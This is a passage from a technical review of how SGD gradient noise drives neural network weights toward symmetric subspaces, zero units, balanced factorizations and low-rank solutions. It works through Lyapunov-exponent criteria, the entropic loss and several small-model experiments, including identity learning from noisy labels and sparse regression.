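| 0.1 | 0.9 or 1.12 | 1.004 | 1.03 | escapes slowly |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or 1.6 | 0.894 | 1.41 | collapses |
| 1 | 0 or 2.2 | 0 | 2.42 | lands exactly on zero |
| 1.5 | 0.5 or 2.8 | 1.18 | 4.05 | blows up |

Expanding the logarithm to second order gives a simpler condition,

η > −2E[h] / E[h²],

which puts the lower end at 0.164 in this example. The numerator measures how strongly the average loss pushes outward, and the denominator is mostly noise. Averaging over minibatches of ten cuts the variance of h tenfold and moves this threshold from 0.164 to about 1.5.

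For gradient noise to make the subspace attractive, the learning rate must be large but not too large, as the 2023 paper by Ziyin and colleagues states. When η is very large, Λ is close to log η + E log|h|, which is positive. The second-order condition has no upper limit only because the expansion fails there. Accounts of this result often wrongly say that any sufficiently large learning rate works. Ziyin, for instance, writes that the exponent is negative for a large learning rate. Chen and colleagues saw the upper limit in a network with two hidden units, where a higher learning rate made the units merge faster until, past a threshold, they stopped merging. If h is negative on every minibatch, every factor exceeds 1 and no learning rate makes the subspace attractive.

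Above the upper end, SGD leaves because its steps overshoot, and it would leave a true minimum for the same reason. Below the lower end, it escapes in a useful direction, but perhaps very slowly. The 2021 paper gives a formula for the fastest escape at learning rates up to 1. In the example here, escape is fastest at η = 1/12, where the distance grows by only 0.4% per step, so a thousandfold increase takes about 1,700 steps.

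Weight decay replaces h with h + 2γ in the criterion. In this example, the subspace attracts full-batch gradient descent only when γ > 0.05. For SGD at η = 0.1, where noise alone is too weak to cause collapse, a γ of about 0.02 is enough. The two effects therefore add up, so noise can lower the weight decay needed for collapse.

### Typical runs collapse while the average run escapes

At η = 0.5, the distance shrinks by about 11% per step on a typical run, but its mean square grows by about 41% per step. After 100 steps, the median distance is about 0.00001 times the starting distance, while the root mean square is over 20 million times the starting distance. Only about 3% of runs end up farther away than they started, because that takes at least 60 expanding steps out of 100. The mean square still grows because it is dominated by the rare runs with far more expanding steps than that.

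In this linear model the distance goes to zero on almost every path, and hence in probability, but not in mean square. Ziyin and colleagues proved in 2023 that mean-square convergence is impossible at saddle points. The expected displacement follows full-batch gradient descent exactly, so it grows whenever the start has any component along an escape direction, and the mean distance cannot go to zero while the mean displacement grows. Someone who tracks only expected losses or expected squared distances will therefore conclude that training escapes the saddle, even when nearly every run converges to it.

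In a real network, the large excursions also take runs outside the region where the linear model holds. Some of those runs may reach another solution and stay there. A negative exponent guarantees capture only for runs that start close enough to the symmetric subspace, unless something brings the others back, as in the double well.

The 2021 paper includes simulations with such a restoring force, produced by adding w⁴/4 to a quadratic loss whose curvature was 1 or −2 with equal chance. The added term creates minima on both sides of zero. At a learning rate of 0.8, none of the 2,000 runs ended at a minimum, although many had started close to one. The paper also reports training a one-unit network, w₂(w₁x)², on a single input with a label of −1 or 2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the minimum loss of 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle w₁ = w₂ = 0, with a loss of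 2.5, and above about 0.11 they diverged. The paper presents these results as worst cases and leaves open whether larger networks behave this way.

### What the stochastic differential equation leaves out

For the two-valued example, the condition of Chen and colleagues gives a lower end of 0.165, between the exact value and the second-order one, but no upper end. A path of the differential equation cannot overshoot zero, whereas SGD reverses the sign of the displacement whenever ηh > 1. The equation also keeps only the mean and variance of h, so it cannot represent the case η = 1, where half of all minibatches send the weight exactly to zero. Chen and colleagues leave extending their proofs to discrete SGD as future work.

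Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, identify the same gap at ordinary minima. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η, but these differential equations contain no such instability. Differences in curvature between minibatches lower the threshold. In one dimension, where h is the minibatch curvature, the mean square distance from the minimum grows once E[h²]/E[h] exceeds 2/η, and that ratio increases with the variance of h. Schmid and Murray's own equations keep the finite step but describe the weights by a mean and a covariance, and they fail when the distribution is far from Gaussian. Collapse produces such a distribution, with most runs near zero and a few very far from it.

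The continuous-time appendix of the 2021 paper by Ziyin and colleagues also does not capture the upper escape regime. It places collapse at the point where the density becomes infinite at zero. As the double well shows, that point comes too early, and here it gives half the correct critical learning rate. The appendix also shows that if part of the noise keeps a constant strength at zero, the weights spread around zero with a finite width instead of converging to it. Artificially injected noise can thus undo an exact collapse while leaving the weights close to the subspace.

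### Type-II saddles

Much of the theory of how SGD escapes saddle points assumes that gradient noise persists at the saddle and pushes the weights away from it. The 2023 paper calls such points type-I saddles. At a type-II saddle, the gradient of every example is zero in all directions of non-positive curvature, so SGD can begin to escape only if the weights are already displaced from the saddle. Saddles on symmetric subspaces are type-II when all their escape directions are transverse to the subspace.

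A ReLU unit whose output weight u is zero can be at either type of saddle. If its input weights w are not zero, u receives a different gradient from each example, and the saddle is type I. If w is also zero, every gradient is zero and the saddle is type II. Ziyin and colleagues compared escapes from the two types in ReLU networks, using a saddle with identical units for type II. Training runs left the type-I saddle at once, but stayed at the type-II saddle for a long time before leaving exponentially, as a multiplicative process would. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that if the activation function passes through the origin and is roughly linear there, the all-zero network is a type-II saddle unless it is a local minimum. Since common initializations use small weights, many networks start training near such a saddle.

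Their simplest model is a linear unit with weights u and w. As with the tanh unit at zero, the combinations w + u and w − u have curvatures −xy and +xy, and they evolve separately. Suppose xy is 1.2 or −1 with equal chance, so that w + u has the curvatures of the worked example. The average of xy is positive, so a correct solution has weights of the same sign. As the learning rate rises, the linear model passes through four phases:

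- Below 0.167, w + u grows and w − u shrinks, so the unit learns the correct sign.
- Between 0.167 and about 1.21, both combinations shrink and the unit dies.
- Between 1.21 and 1.38, only w + u shrinks, and the weights grow with opposite signs. The unit learns the reverse of the average signal.
- Above 1.38, both combinations grow.

In their phase diagrams, the third phase seems to disappear for large Gaussian datasets, but the low-noise edge of the collapse phase looks much the same for every dataset they drew.

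The fluctuations in curvature can arise even without minibatches. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a network of two tanh units on eight data points with full-batch gradient descent, at a very high learning rate of 2.7. Inside the subspace where the units are identical, the weights moved chaotically, so the transverse curvature kept changing. Both transverse Lyapunov exponents were negative (−0.019 and −0.181), which makes capture likely near the subspace, and many runs converged to it. But capture isn't certain at any given starting point, because the larger exponent, measured over stretches of 32 steps, was positive 29% of the time. Starting points that lead elsewhere therefore lie arbitrarily close to ones that lead into the subspace, and halving the share of unpredictable outcomes would require specifying the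 initial weights almost 10,000 times more precisely.

### Many transverse directions

Symmetric subspaces in real networks have many transverse directions, which greatly changes the effect of noise. For example, if two units each have 100 input weights, a bias and 100 output weights, 201 directions lead out of the subspace where the units are identical.

Let r be the distance from the subspace, and suppose that the loss has average curvature h in all k transverse directions and that each direction receives independent noise of strength σr. Itô's lemma then gives

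drift of log r = −h + (k − 2)σ²/2.

Noise along the line from the subspace to the weights lowers log r by σ²/2 on average, as in one dimension. A kick at right angles to that line lengthens the distance from r to r√(1 + σ²), by Pythagoras, which raises log r by about σ²/2. With one direction along the line and k − 1 across it, the total average change in log r is (k − 2)σ²/2. Noise alone therefore pulls the weights toward the subspace for k = 1, has no net effect for k = 2 and pushes them away for k ≥ 3. With 201 directions, curvature or weight decay has to overcome an outward push of 199σ²/2.

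Chen and colleagues' general theorem contains this limit. Write D for the matrix version of the diffusion term and tr D⊥ for the total noise in the transverse directions. The subspace is attractive if, for some δ > 0, every point on it and every unit vector n pointing out of it, the second derivative along n of nᵀDn exceeds δ and that of

L − ½ tr D⊥ + (1 − δ) nᵀDn

is positive. Total noise counts against attraction and noise along n counts in favour. For isotropic noise, Ramachandran and Sra state the resulting limit as k < 2(1 − α), where α is a small positive exponent in their proof, so only k = 1 qualifies.

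Noise pulls parameters toward the subspace at a given moment only if more than half of the total transverse variance lies along the current displacement. This can happen in high dimensions if minibatches push with different strengths but along the same directions, meaning their transverse Hessian blocks share eigenvectors. Ziyin and colleagues call this assumption the diagonal approximation. Under it, each eigenvector has its own one-dimensional exponent E log|1 − ηhᵢ|, and the subspace attracts if all of these exponents are negative, however many there are.

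The diagonal case also shows that Chen and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary. If k separate coordinates have independent noise of equal relative strength σ, each one collapses when h > −σ²/2. The general condition instead requires h > σ²(½ − 1/k), a positive threshold for k ≥ 3, because it has to hold in every direction, including those where all the coordinates are equal and most of the noise is perpendicular to the displacement. Over time, though, one coordinate becomes much larger than the others, and from then on nearly all the noise lies along the displacement. Chen and colleagues leave open the question of a necessary condition for the general case.

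Without shared eigenvectors, an exact criterion still exists. Ziyin and colleagues use the Furstenberg–Kesten theorem on products of random matrices to show that the linearized dynamics converge if and only if the largest Lyapunov exponent of the product of the matrices I − ηH_B is negative. There is rarely a formula for that exponent, but one can estimate it by simulation. A simpler sufficient condition is E log‖I − ηH_B‖ < 0, where the norm is the most that a minibatch can stretch any displacement. (Their version uses the largest eigenvalue of H_B. For small steps it should be the smallest, which gives the largest stretch.)

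Whether the gradient noise from different minibatches lies along the same directions depends on the data. Consider a tanh unit near zero with d inputs x, input weights w and one output weight u. For an example with error e, SGD adds ηeu·x to w and ηe(w·x) to u. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and e is pure noise with variance s². The total variance of the step is η²s²(du² + ‖w‖²), and the part along the unit's displacement from zero is 4η²s²u²‖w‖²/(u² + ‖w‖²). With one input and |u| = |w|, all the noise lies along the displacement and pulls the unit toward zero. With four or more inputs, less than half of the variance lies along the displacement, whatever the ratio of ‖w‖ to |u|, so the noise pushes the unit away from zero. For noise to drive such a unit to zero, most of the variance in its inputs would have to lie in very few directions.

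The available tests do not fully agree with this calculation. Ziyin and colleagues tested the diagonal approximation on a two-layer linear network and found that it predicted the rank well, but each training example had only one nonzero input, which builds in the favourable structure. They also report low-rank solutions for networks with 200 independent normal inputs, roughly where the one-dimensional formula predicts them. By the calculation above, noise acting on a single unit near zero does not explain these solutions.

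### Conditions for Adam and AdamW

Near a zero unit the gradients shrink, and so does Adam's denominator. This raises the effective learning rate, possibly beyond the range in which the zero unit is attractive. In a 2021 paper, Ziyin and colleagues also analysed AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose denominator never decreases. They proved that AMSGrad, which eventually acts like SGD with a fixed learning rate, can converge to a local maximum. In simulations, Adam without momentum also converged to the maximum, but Adam with momentum stayed away from it.

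Ramachandran and Sra's 2026 conditions cover pairs of exchangeable units. They allow heavy-tailed gradient noise, in which extreme values are so common that the variance may be infinite, but require training to clip gradients at a fixed size, which makes the variance finite. They also require Adam's denominators to stay above a positive minimum and hardly change over the period in question. This is plausible for two identical units, because their shared gradient need not vanish, but much less plausible for a unit whose parameters are approaching zero.

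Under these assumptions, the condition on the squared distance between the units resembles the one for SGD. The pull of the loss, AdamW's direct shrinking of the weights and the noise along the displacement must together outweigh the total transverse noise and two further terms. The first comes from the slightly different denominators of the two units, which push them apart. The second combines the lag from momentum, the bias from clipping and the errors in Adam's running averages. If the condition holds everywhere between an inner and an outer radius, there is an upper bound on the chance that the units cross the outer radius before reaching the inner one, and this bound shrinks as the units start closer together. The mismatch in denominators shifts the trap slightly off the subspace, so the theorem does not prove that the units become identical.

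Ramachandran and Sra measured the balance on pairs of feed-forward units in a small transformer that they trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The balance held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints, and at 62 to 66% of checkpoints where the units were already close. The theorem requires it to hold throughout, so these measurements do not establish trapping over the whole run. Dropout, which separates identical units, was also active. Sudden instabilities interrupted the run about once every 1.4 memory lengths of Adam's squared-gradient average, and the guarantee covers less than one interval between them.

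## Gradient noise along continuous symmetries, and the identity-learning experiment

Gradient noise also has an effect that is easy to confuse with collapse. With a continuous symmetry such as rescaling, every solution belongs to a family of weight settings with the same loss. Gradient flow stops at the first minimum it reaches, but SGD keeps drifting along the family until the noise in different groups of weights balances. The balanced point may lie in a symmetric subspace or far from one, depending on how the network's weights represent its function.

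### How two weights drift into balance

Suppose the loss depends on u and w only through their product, and let r be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to uw. The gradient is rw for u and ru for w. Under gradient flow, u² and w² both change at the rate −2ruw, so u² − w² stays constant. If the best product is 1, a run that starts at u = 3 and w = 0.1 ends near u = 3.02 and w = 0.33. A run with a different start ends elsewhere on the hyperbola uw = 1.

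One SGD step, by contrast, gives

(u − ηrw)² − (w − ηru)² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − w²).

The first-order terms in η cancel, and the remaining term shrinks the difference whatever the sign of r, as long as the steps are small. Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks it, but only until r reaches zero at the minimum. With noisy labels, the minibatch r keeps fluctuating at the minimum, so SGD keeps shrinking the difference until |u| = |w|. For the loss (uwx − y)² with batches of one, and with inputs and label noise that both have variance 1, r² averages 4 at the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.01, u² − w² therefore shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,500 steps.

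Weight decay also favours |u| = |w| in this example, but gradient noise and weight decay favour different norms when u and w are vectors. Each step then changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by η² times the difference in squared gradient norms, so the drift stops when the gradients for u and w have the same mean square. In a linear unit with d independent inputs of variance 1, input weights w and a single output weight u, the mean squared gradient at the minimum is proportional to ‖w‖² for u and to d·u² for w. The drift therefore stops when ‖w‖² = d·u². With 100 inputs, the input weights end up with ten times the norm of the output weight, whereas weight decay would make the norms equal.

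The Stanford AI Lab tested this rule on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, over 100 epochs without weight decay. The difference in squared norms between matching channels of two adjacent layers followed the accumulated difference in squared gradients almost exactly. This confirms the rule for each step but doesn't show that the network reached balance.

### One balanced point in each family

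*Law of Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proved that minibatch noise drives weights toward balance under rescaling. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to every symmetry of the form θ → e^(λA)θ, where A is a symmetric matrix and λ is any number. For rescaling, A has the eigenvalue 1 for the weights in u and −1 for those in w. Gradient flow conserves θᵀAθ, and one SGD step without weight decay changes it by exactly η²gᵀAg.

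The proof that balance occurs at only one point is short. Moving the weights along the family by λ changes each minibatch gradient from g to e^(−λA)g. If A has eigenvalues μᵢ and gᵢ is the gradient along the i-th eigenvector, the average change in θᵀAθ per step is therefore η² times

Σᵢ μᵢ e^(−2λμᵢ) E[gᵢ²].

Every term falls as λ rises, whether μᵢ is positive or negative. If there is noise along eigenvectors with positive μᵢ and along eigenvectors with negative μᵢ, the sum falls from +∞ to −∞ and crosses zero exactly once. The conserved quantity θᵀAθ rises with λ, so the drift on either side points back toward the crossing.

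The theorem has several conditions:

- The symmetry must hold on every data point.
- The gradients must not all vanish. If the network fits every data point exactly, the drift stops wherever the weights happen to be.
- A must have eigenvalues of both signs for the balanced point to be finite. For weights in front of a batch normalization layer, A is the identity, so without weight decay their norm can only grow.

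The theorem also describes only the average drift at fixed weights. During training, the balanced point moves as the weights change. To prove that SGD reaches this moving point, Ziyin and colleagues assume that the point follows Brownian motion with a steady drift and that the restoring force has a positive minimum. In their experiments on linear networks, SGD reached the predicted balance, while gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than an order of magnitude away. The prediction for linear networks also matched the hidden representation of a two-layer tanh network trained with SGD to reproduce 40-dimensional inputs from noisy labels.

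### The entropic loss

The same drift follows from a modified loss function. Over a time η, gradient flow on L moves the weights by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. A gradient descent step contains only the first term. Adding a correction ηR to the loss would add −η²∇R to the flow, which cancels the second term if ∇R = ½H∇L. Since ½H∇L is the gradient of ¼‖∇L‖², a step of gradient descent on L matches gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² up to an error of order η³. Numerical analysts call this method backward error analysis.

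Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, applied the correction to each minibatch and averaged the result. This gives the entropic loss,

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g‖².

At a minimum of L, the added term is η/(4B) times the mean squared gradient of single examples. Among solutions with equal training loss, F is therefore lowest where the gradient varies least from example to example.

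This term breaks most continuous symmetries. Rescaling leaves L unchanged but lengthens some gradients and shortens others, which changes E‖g‖². Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved that a continuous symmetry of L can remain a symmetry of F, across a range of learning rates and weight decay strengths, only if it preserves the norm of the weights. Reflections and other orthogonal symmetries always remain. With weight decay, the minimum of F is a compromise between reducing E‖g‖² and reducing the norm of the weights. For two layers of a ReLU network, η times the difference in their mean squared gradients then equals 4γ times the difference in their squared norms.

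Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, derived the same η/4 term from four measures of how irreversible training is. One measure is how far the weights end up from where they started after a step forward and then a step backward. They also trained a small transformer with Adam to reverse sequences with 5% of the labels corrupted, then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate gave smaller fluctuations in the updates, as the entropic loss predicts when many solutions are available. This test doesn't isolate symmetry, since a network can also reach regions with smaller fluctuations by changing the function it computes.

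Gradient flow on the entropic loss F only approximates SGD. It gives the correct average drift for conserved quantities, since it changes θᵀAθ by η²E[gᵀAg] over a time η. But the average SGD step is exactly −η∇L, while the flow also includes a term from the covariance between minibatch gradients and minibatch Hessians. That term is of order η², the same order as the drift.

The approximation can also mislead about collapse when there are many transverse directions. In F, all noise acts as an inward pull, but noise perpendicular to the displacement actually pushes outward. With a single transverse direction, F curves upward across a symmetric subspace exactly when the second-order condition for collapse holds.

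### Learning the identity from noisy labels

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the entropic loss on a task whose obvious solution is to set all weights to zero. Their network is

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x,

where the identity matrices are skip connections that pass the input through unchanged. The labels are y = x + ε, with random noise ε, and every minibatch contains fresh examples. Zero weights give the best possible predictor, f(x) = x. But so does any invertible first layer I + W₁ followed by its inverse, and the expected loss is the same for all these solutions.

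In the one-dimensional version, each run quickly reached the hyperbola where the two effective weights, 1 + w₁ and 1 + w₂, multiply to 1. It then drifted slowly along the hyperbola until both weights equalled 1 or both equalled −1. These are the balanced points of the two-weight example.

With d dimensions and inputs of variance 1, suppose the first layer multiplies a coordinate by a, the second multiplies it by 1/a, and the label noise in that coordinate has variance λ. If the noise variances average 1, this coordinate adds

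(ηd/B)(a² + λ/a²)

to the entropic loss. The a² comes from the gradient of W₂, which contains the output of the first layer. The λ/a² comes from the gradient of W₁, which contains the label noise multiplied by the second layer. The sum is smallest at a = λ^(1/4). Arditi and colleagues proved that this fourth-root rule gives the minimum over all factorizations of the identity, up to a rotation of the hidden layer.

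Their main experiments used d = 16. With equal noise in every coordinate, the rule requires all singular values of the first layer to equal 1, which makes the layer orthogonal but not necessarily the identity. They trained 16 random seeds for 2 million steps each, with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 64, and averaged the weights over the last 1% of training. The first layers were nearly orthogonal and clearly different from the identity. Adding weight decay of 0.01 brought them close to the identity, because zero weights then minimize both the entropic term and the penalty.

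When the noise is unequal, gradient noise and weight decay favor different singular values. Over five runs with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 16, the singular values without weight decay closely followed the fourth roots of the noise variances. Weight decay pulled them toward 1, and they stayed close to the predicted values. For a noise variance of 1/16, the predicted singular value is 0.5 without weight decay, 0.79 at γ = 0.005 and 0.96 at γ = 0.05. It does not reach 1 at any finite γ because, as in linear regression with a single weight, the pull against the penalty does not fade at zero weights.

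In deeper networks, the unequal noise affects only the first and last layers. For three layers, Arditi and colleagues predicted that the singular values of the first layer are proportional to λ^(1/4), those of the last are proportional to λ^(−1/4), and those of the middle layer are all equal. They found this in six runs. Networks with four and five layers, trained with d = 8, gave the same pattern.

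Since the middle layers only rotate and rescale, every hidden layer holds the same representation up to rotation and scale. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang had proved a more general version, in which two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed data also share their hidden representations in this sense. The proof assumes no weight decay and a learning rate close to zero. With vanishing weight decay and no noise, the result fails. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) identifies at least six ways the representations can fail to match.

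The selected solution also need not be flat. In the identity task, each coordinate contributes to the trace of the Hessian in proportion to a² + 1/a². For a noise variance of 1/16, this sum is 4.25 at the fourth-root solution and 2 at zero weights. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that SGD in a solvable model prefers a flat minimum only if the label noise is equal across outputs, and can otherwise converge to an arbitrarily sharp one.

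### Where the predictions fail

The prediction failed most clearly when both the inputs and the label noise had unequal variances. In a two-dimensional test with eight runs per setting, Arditi and colleagues rotated the main axes of the inputs relative to those of the noise. The prediction worked much better when the axes were parallel or perpendicular than when they were 45 degrees apart. The error at 45 degrees grew as the ratio of the variances rose from 3 to 10. Lowering the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005 did not remove this error, which should have shrunk with the learning rate if neglected higher-order terms were responsible. The covariance term that separates the entropic loss from the average SGD step is large enough to be a possible cause, but Arditi and colleagues leave the question open.

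The starting point still matters. Solutions whose first layer has a positive determinant form one connected set, and those with a negative determinant form another. Drift along the solutions cannot cross between them. In runs with equal noise and larger initial weights, some networks ended in the negative set. Weight decay then led the first layer to a matrix with one eigenvalue near −1 and the rest near 1, because it could not reach the identity.

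All of these experiments used a constant learning rate and fresh data, without momentum or Adam. On a finite dataset that the network can fit exactly, the gradient noise and the drift it causes would disappear.

### Factored weights collapse to zero

Arditi and colleagues then replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB of two square matrices. The linear network can still compute the same functions, but its gradients are different. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, and vice versa, so when both matrices are zero, every gradient vanishes on every data point and the entropic term is zero. They proved that no other solution of the identity task has this property.

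The point A = B = 0 is also a symmetric subspace, since flipping the signs of both A and B leaves AB unchanged. Zero is not a symmetric subspace when W₁ and W₂ are trained directly. Each example still gives them a gradient at zero that depends on its label noise, so they can move away from it.

The experiment compared direct and factored networks that started from the same nonzero matrices, with d = 16, a learning rate of 0.02, batches of 64 and no weight decay. Each setting had six runs of 800,000 steps. Arditi and colleagues also tested blocks with ReLU activations, h + W·ReLU(h) for direct weights and h + A·ReLU(Bh) for factored ones. The table shows the root mean square of what the learned branches added to the signal, relative to the input and summed over both blocks.

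| Activation | Label noise | Direct weights | Factored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | equal | 0.915 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | equal | 0.868 | 0.0028 |
| Linear | unequal | 1.203 | 0.0016 |
| ReLU | unequal | 0.805 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned the identity to within 1% of the input's size, so the direct networks kept large branches that cancelled each other. The ReLU comparison is less controlled than the linear one because the direct and factored ReLU blocks compute different functions.

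The factors collapse because the loss and the noise act together. Noise alone pushes them outward when they are very close to zero, just as it pushes a unit with many inputs away from zero in the earlier calculation. Suppose that the loss requires a single product ab to be zero. Any a with b = 0, or any b with a = 0, meets this requirement, but the noise balances only when |a| = |b|, so both must be zero. For the matrices in this experiment, the entropic term near zero is the same as weight decay of strength ηd/B = 0.005 when the noise is equal in every coordinate. At very small weights, the loss becomes too flat to keep the product near zero, so the factors should settle at a small nonzero size.

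Even with factored weights, collapse may depend on the initial weights. In one dimension, the entropic term has another local minimum where both effective weights equal −1 and none of the factors is zero. The factored runs all started with a positive determinant, so they did not test whether networks that start with a negative determinant collapse.

Noise therefore leads to a symmetric solution when the parametrization makes the gradients vanish there and the loss permits it. Products of weights often meet the first condition. For example, the gradients of attention's query and key matrices vanish in any direction where both have lost rank. Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024) studied this loss of rank in two-layer linear networks, using continuous-time models of training. Gradient descent preserved the weights' initial rank, whereas SGD with label noise reduced it from any starting point.

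## Experiments in small models where the collapse point can be calculated

The factored networks in the identity task had nothing to learn, because zero weights already gave the best predictor. A harder test uses a task where there is something to learn and measures how much noise it takes to collapse the weights. In a few small models, a formula gives this noise level in advance.

Each formula applies the collapse condition from the proofs on gradient noise. The condition compares the signal, which is the average push away from zero that the data give a weight, with the noise in that push. Even a useful weight therefore collapses if its signal is too small compared with the noise in its gradient.

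### One unit with noisy labels

Chen and colleagues worked out the threshold for a unit with one input weight and one output weight, f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x). They added fresh noise of variance ζ² to the labels at every step and scaled it to act like the noise from a batch of one. Near zero the unit is almost linear, and w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ evolve separately. If c is the average of xy and q the average of x², the logarithms of their sizes drift at the rates

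±σ′(0)c − ½ηζ²σ′(0)²q.

Both rates are negative, and the unit dies, when

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx².

The right-hand side is the absolute value of the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. Chen and colleagues used 32 data points with a slope of about 1, so for an activation with σ′(0) = 1, the unit should collapse to zero once ηζ² exceeds about 2. They simulated 1,000 runs at each noise level, and the share that ended within 0.01 of zero jumped at the predicted threshold.

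The initial weights in this test had a standard deviation of 0.001, so nearly every run began inside the region that counted as collapsed. The experiment therefore shows that noise keeps a small unit from growing, but it does not show that noise makes a large one collapse. The simulations also used the same stochastic differential equation as the theorem, so they could not reveal errors in that approximation.

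In a 2023 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained a unit with the swish activation, x times the logistic function of x, using ordinary SGD on 100 points with very noisy labels. The loss has a sharp minimum (largest curvature 7.7), a flat minimum (3.0) and a saddle at zero. As the learning rate increased, runs from both minima jumped to zero at about the rate where the Lyapunov exponent at zero turns negative, and diverged at still higher rates. A theory based on mean squared distances predicts instead that a rising learning rate will drive SGD from the sharp minimum to the flat one. The unit at zero generalized much better than the unit at the flat minimum and slightly worse than the unit at the sharp one.

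### Sparse regression from products of weights

Ziyin trained the same linear regression in two forms, one that learned the 200 coefficients directly and one that wrote each coefficient as a product uᵢwᵢ, which adds a rescaling symmetry. Both used SGD with a batch size of one and fresh data for 100,000 steps, without weight decay or momentum. The product form became sparser as the learning rate rose, while the direct form did not become sparse at any learning rate.

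As in the identity task, the gradient of a directly trained weight stays noisy at zero, while the gradients of two weights multiplied together vanish when both are zero. Each true coefficient was 1/200 = 0.005. If the label noise has variance 1 and the loss is ½(f − y)², a directly trained coefficient at a learning rate of 0.001 fluctuates around 0.005 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so it often crosses zero but never stays there. In the product form, each pair of weights has the one-dimensional noise that the theory requires, and according to the second-order condition it collapses at a learning rate of about 0.01.

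According to *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023), many first-order methods that train the coefficients directly on noiseless data reach the same solution whatever the step size, as long as they converge. When each coefficient is a product of weights, the step size and gradient noise can change the solution.

Ziyin and colleagues also separated the effect of noise from that of weight decay. They trained a product-form regression whose local minima all match the lasso solution (linear regression with an L1 penalty), on data for which the lasso sets half the coefficients to zero. SGD converged to that solution at small learning rates but to sparser ones at large learning rates. These sparser solutions are saddle points of the loss, so weight decay alone cannot explain them.

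All 200 true coefficients in Ziyin's regression were nonzero, so a sparse solution was wrong, but setting them all to zero raises the expected squared error by only 0.005. When most of the true coefficients are zero, the bias toward sparsity can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved that if only κ of d coefficients are nonzero, SGD with label noise on a product-form model needs roughly κ ln d examples. Gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d.

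### Rank loss in a factored matrix

Ziyin's third test used a linear network f(x) = WUx with 200 inputs, 200 hidden units and 200 outputs. The labels were y = μx + (1 − μ)ε, so a smaller μ means a weaker signal and more noise. The noise variance fell from 2 in the first output to 0.01 in the last. For a single direction with noise variance v, the second-order condition for collapse is

η > 2μ / (3μ² + (1 − μ)²v).

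At μ = 0.06 this gives a learning rate of 0.07 for the first output and 0.64 for the tenth, so the noisiest directions should vanish first and the rank should fall gradually. Ziyin found that the rank fell as the learning rate or the label noise increased, again without weight decay.

The formula cannot fully explain this effect, because noise alone pushes a unit away from zero when there are this many independent inputs. The loss and the noise may act together, as they did in the factored identity task. Ziyin and colleagues also saw tanh networks of the same size lose rank under SGD. With Adam, linear, tanh, ReLU and swish networks all lost rank at similar learning rates and noise levels.

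As a control, Ziyin added residual connections, which changed the network to (I + W)(I + U)x. This version stayed at full rank throughout, and Ziyin concluded that the rotation symmetry caused the low rank. The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the new network has the same symmetry. If A = I + W and B = I + U, SGD without weight decay updates A and B exactly as it updates W and U in the original network. The symmetry now acts on A and B, and the low-rank matrices are far from the starting point instead of close to it. The comparison therefore shows that the starting point matters. With weight decay, the updates would also differ, because the penalty would pull A and B toward the identity.

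### Singular modes too weak to learn

The most complete calculation is for a two-layer linear "student" network that learns from a "teacher" matrix. The training labels are the teacher's outputs plus random errors, which stay fixed throughout training. A singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and labels into modes, each with a strength s. Some modes come mostly from the teacher and others only from the errors. Chen and colleagues made four assumptions so that each mode evolves independently:

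- The inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance.
- The student's initial singular vectors match those of the data.
- The two layers start balanced, with the same weight in each mode.
- The gradient noise consists of one independent random number per mode, with variance ζ², and never mixes modes.

Balance is the least restrictive of these, because label noise by itself balances two weights that enter as a product.

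With balanced layers, the weight in each mode follows the double-well equation from the proofs on gradient noise. The student's strength in that mode, ŝ, is the square of the weight. When ŝ is near zero, it typically grows at the rate 2s − ηζ², so if s < ηζ²/2, it shrinks toward zero and the student never learns the mode. For a stronger mode, the long-run distribution of ŝ has mean s − ηζ²/2. This is soft thresholding again, and weight decay of strength γ = ηζ²/4 would give the same value.

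Chen and colleagues conjecture that the mean also follows the path of a network with such weight decay throughout training, but their own equation rules this out. Under that equation, the mean of a small ŝ grows at the rate 2s + ηζ², because rare large values raise the mean while typical values shrink.

### Why a high learning rate early in training can help

Suppose ζ² = 6 and the data contain three modes with strengths 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold ηζ²/2 is 0.3 at η = 0.1 and 0.03 at η = 0.01.

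| Mode strength s | Change in log ŝ near zero per 1,000 steps, η = 0.1 | Long-run mean of ŝ, η = 0.1 | Change in log ŝ near zero per 1,000 steps, η = 0.01 | Long-run mean of ŝ, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +100 | 0.5 | +15.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | −20 | 0 | +3.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | −40 | 0 | +1.4 | 0.07 |

At the high rate, the student learns only the strong mode. After a drop to the low rate, all three modes can grow, but the weak ones must first return to their initial size. After 5,000 high-rate steps, this typically takes about 29,000 low-rate steps for the mode of strength 0.2 and about 143,000 for the mode of strength 0.1. After 500 high-rate steps, it takes a tenth as long. The length of the high-rate phase therefore matters even after the loss has stopped changing, because the weak modes keep shrinking.

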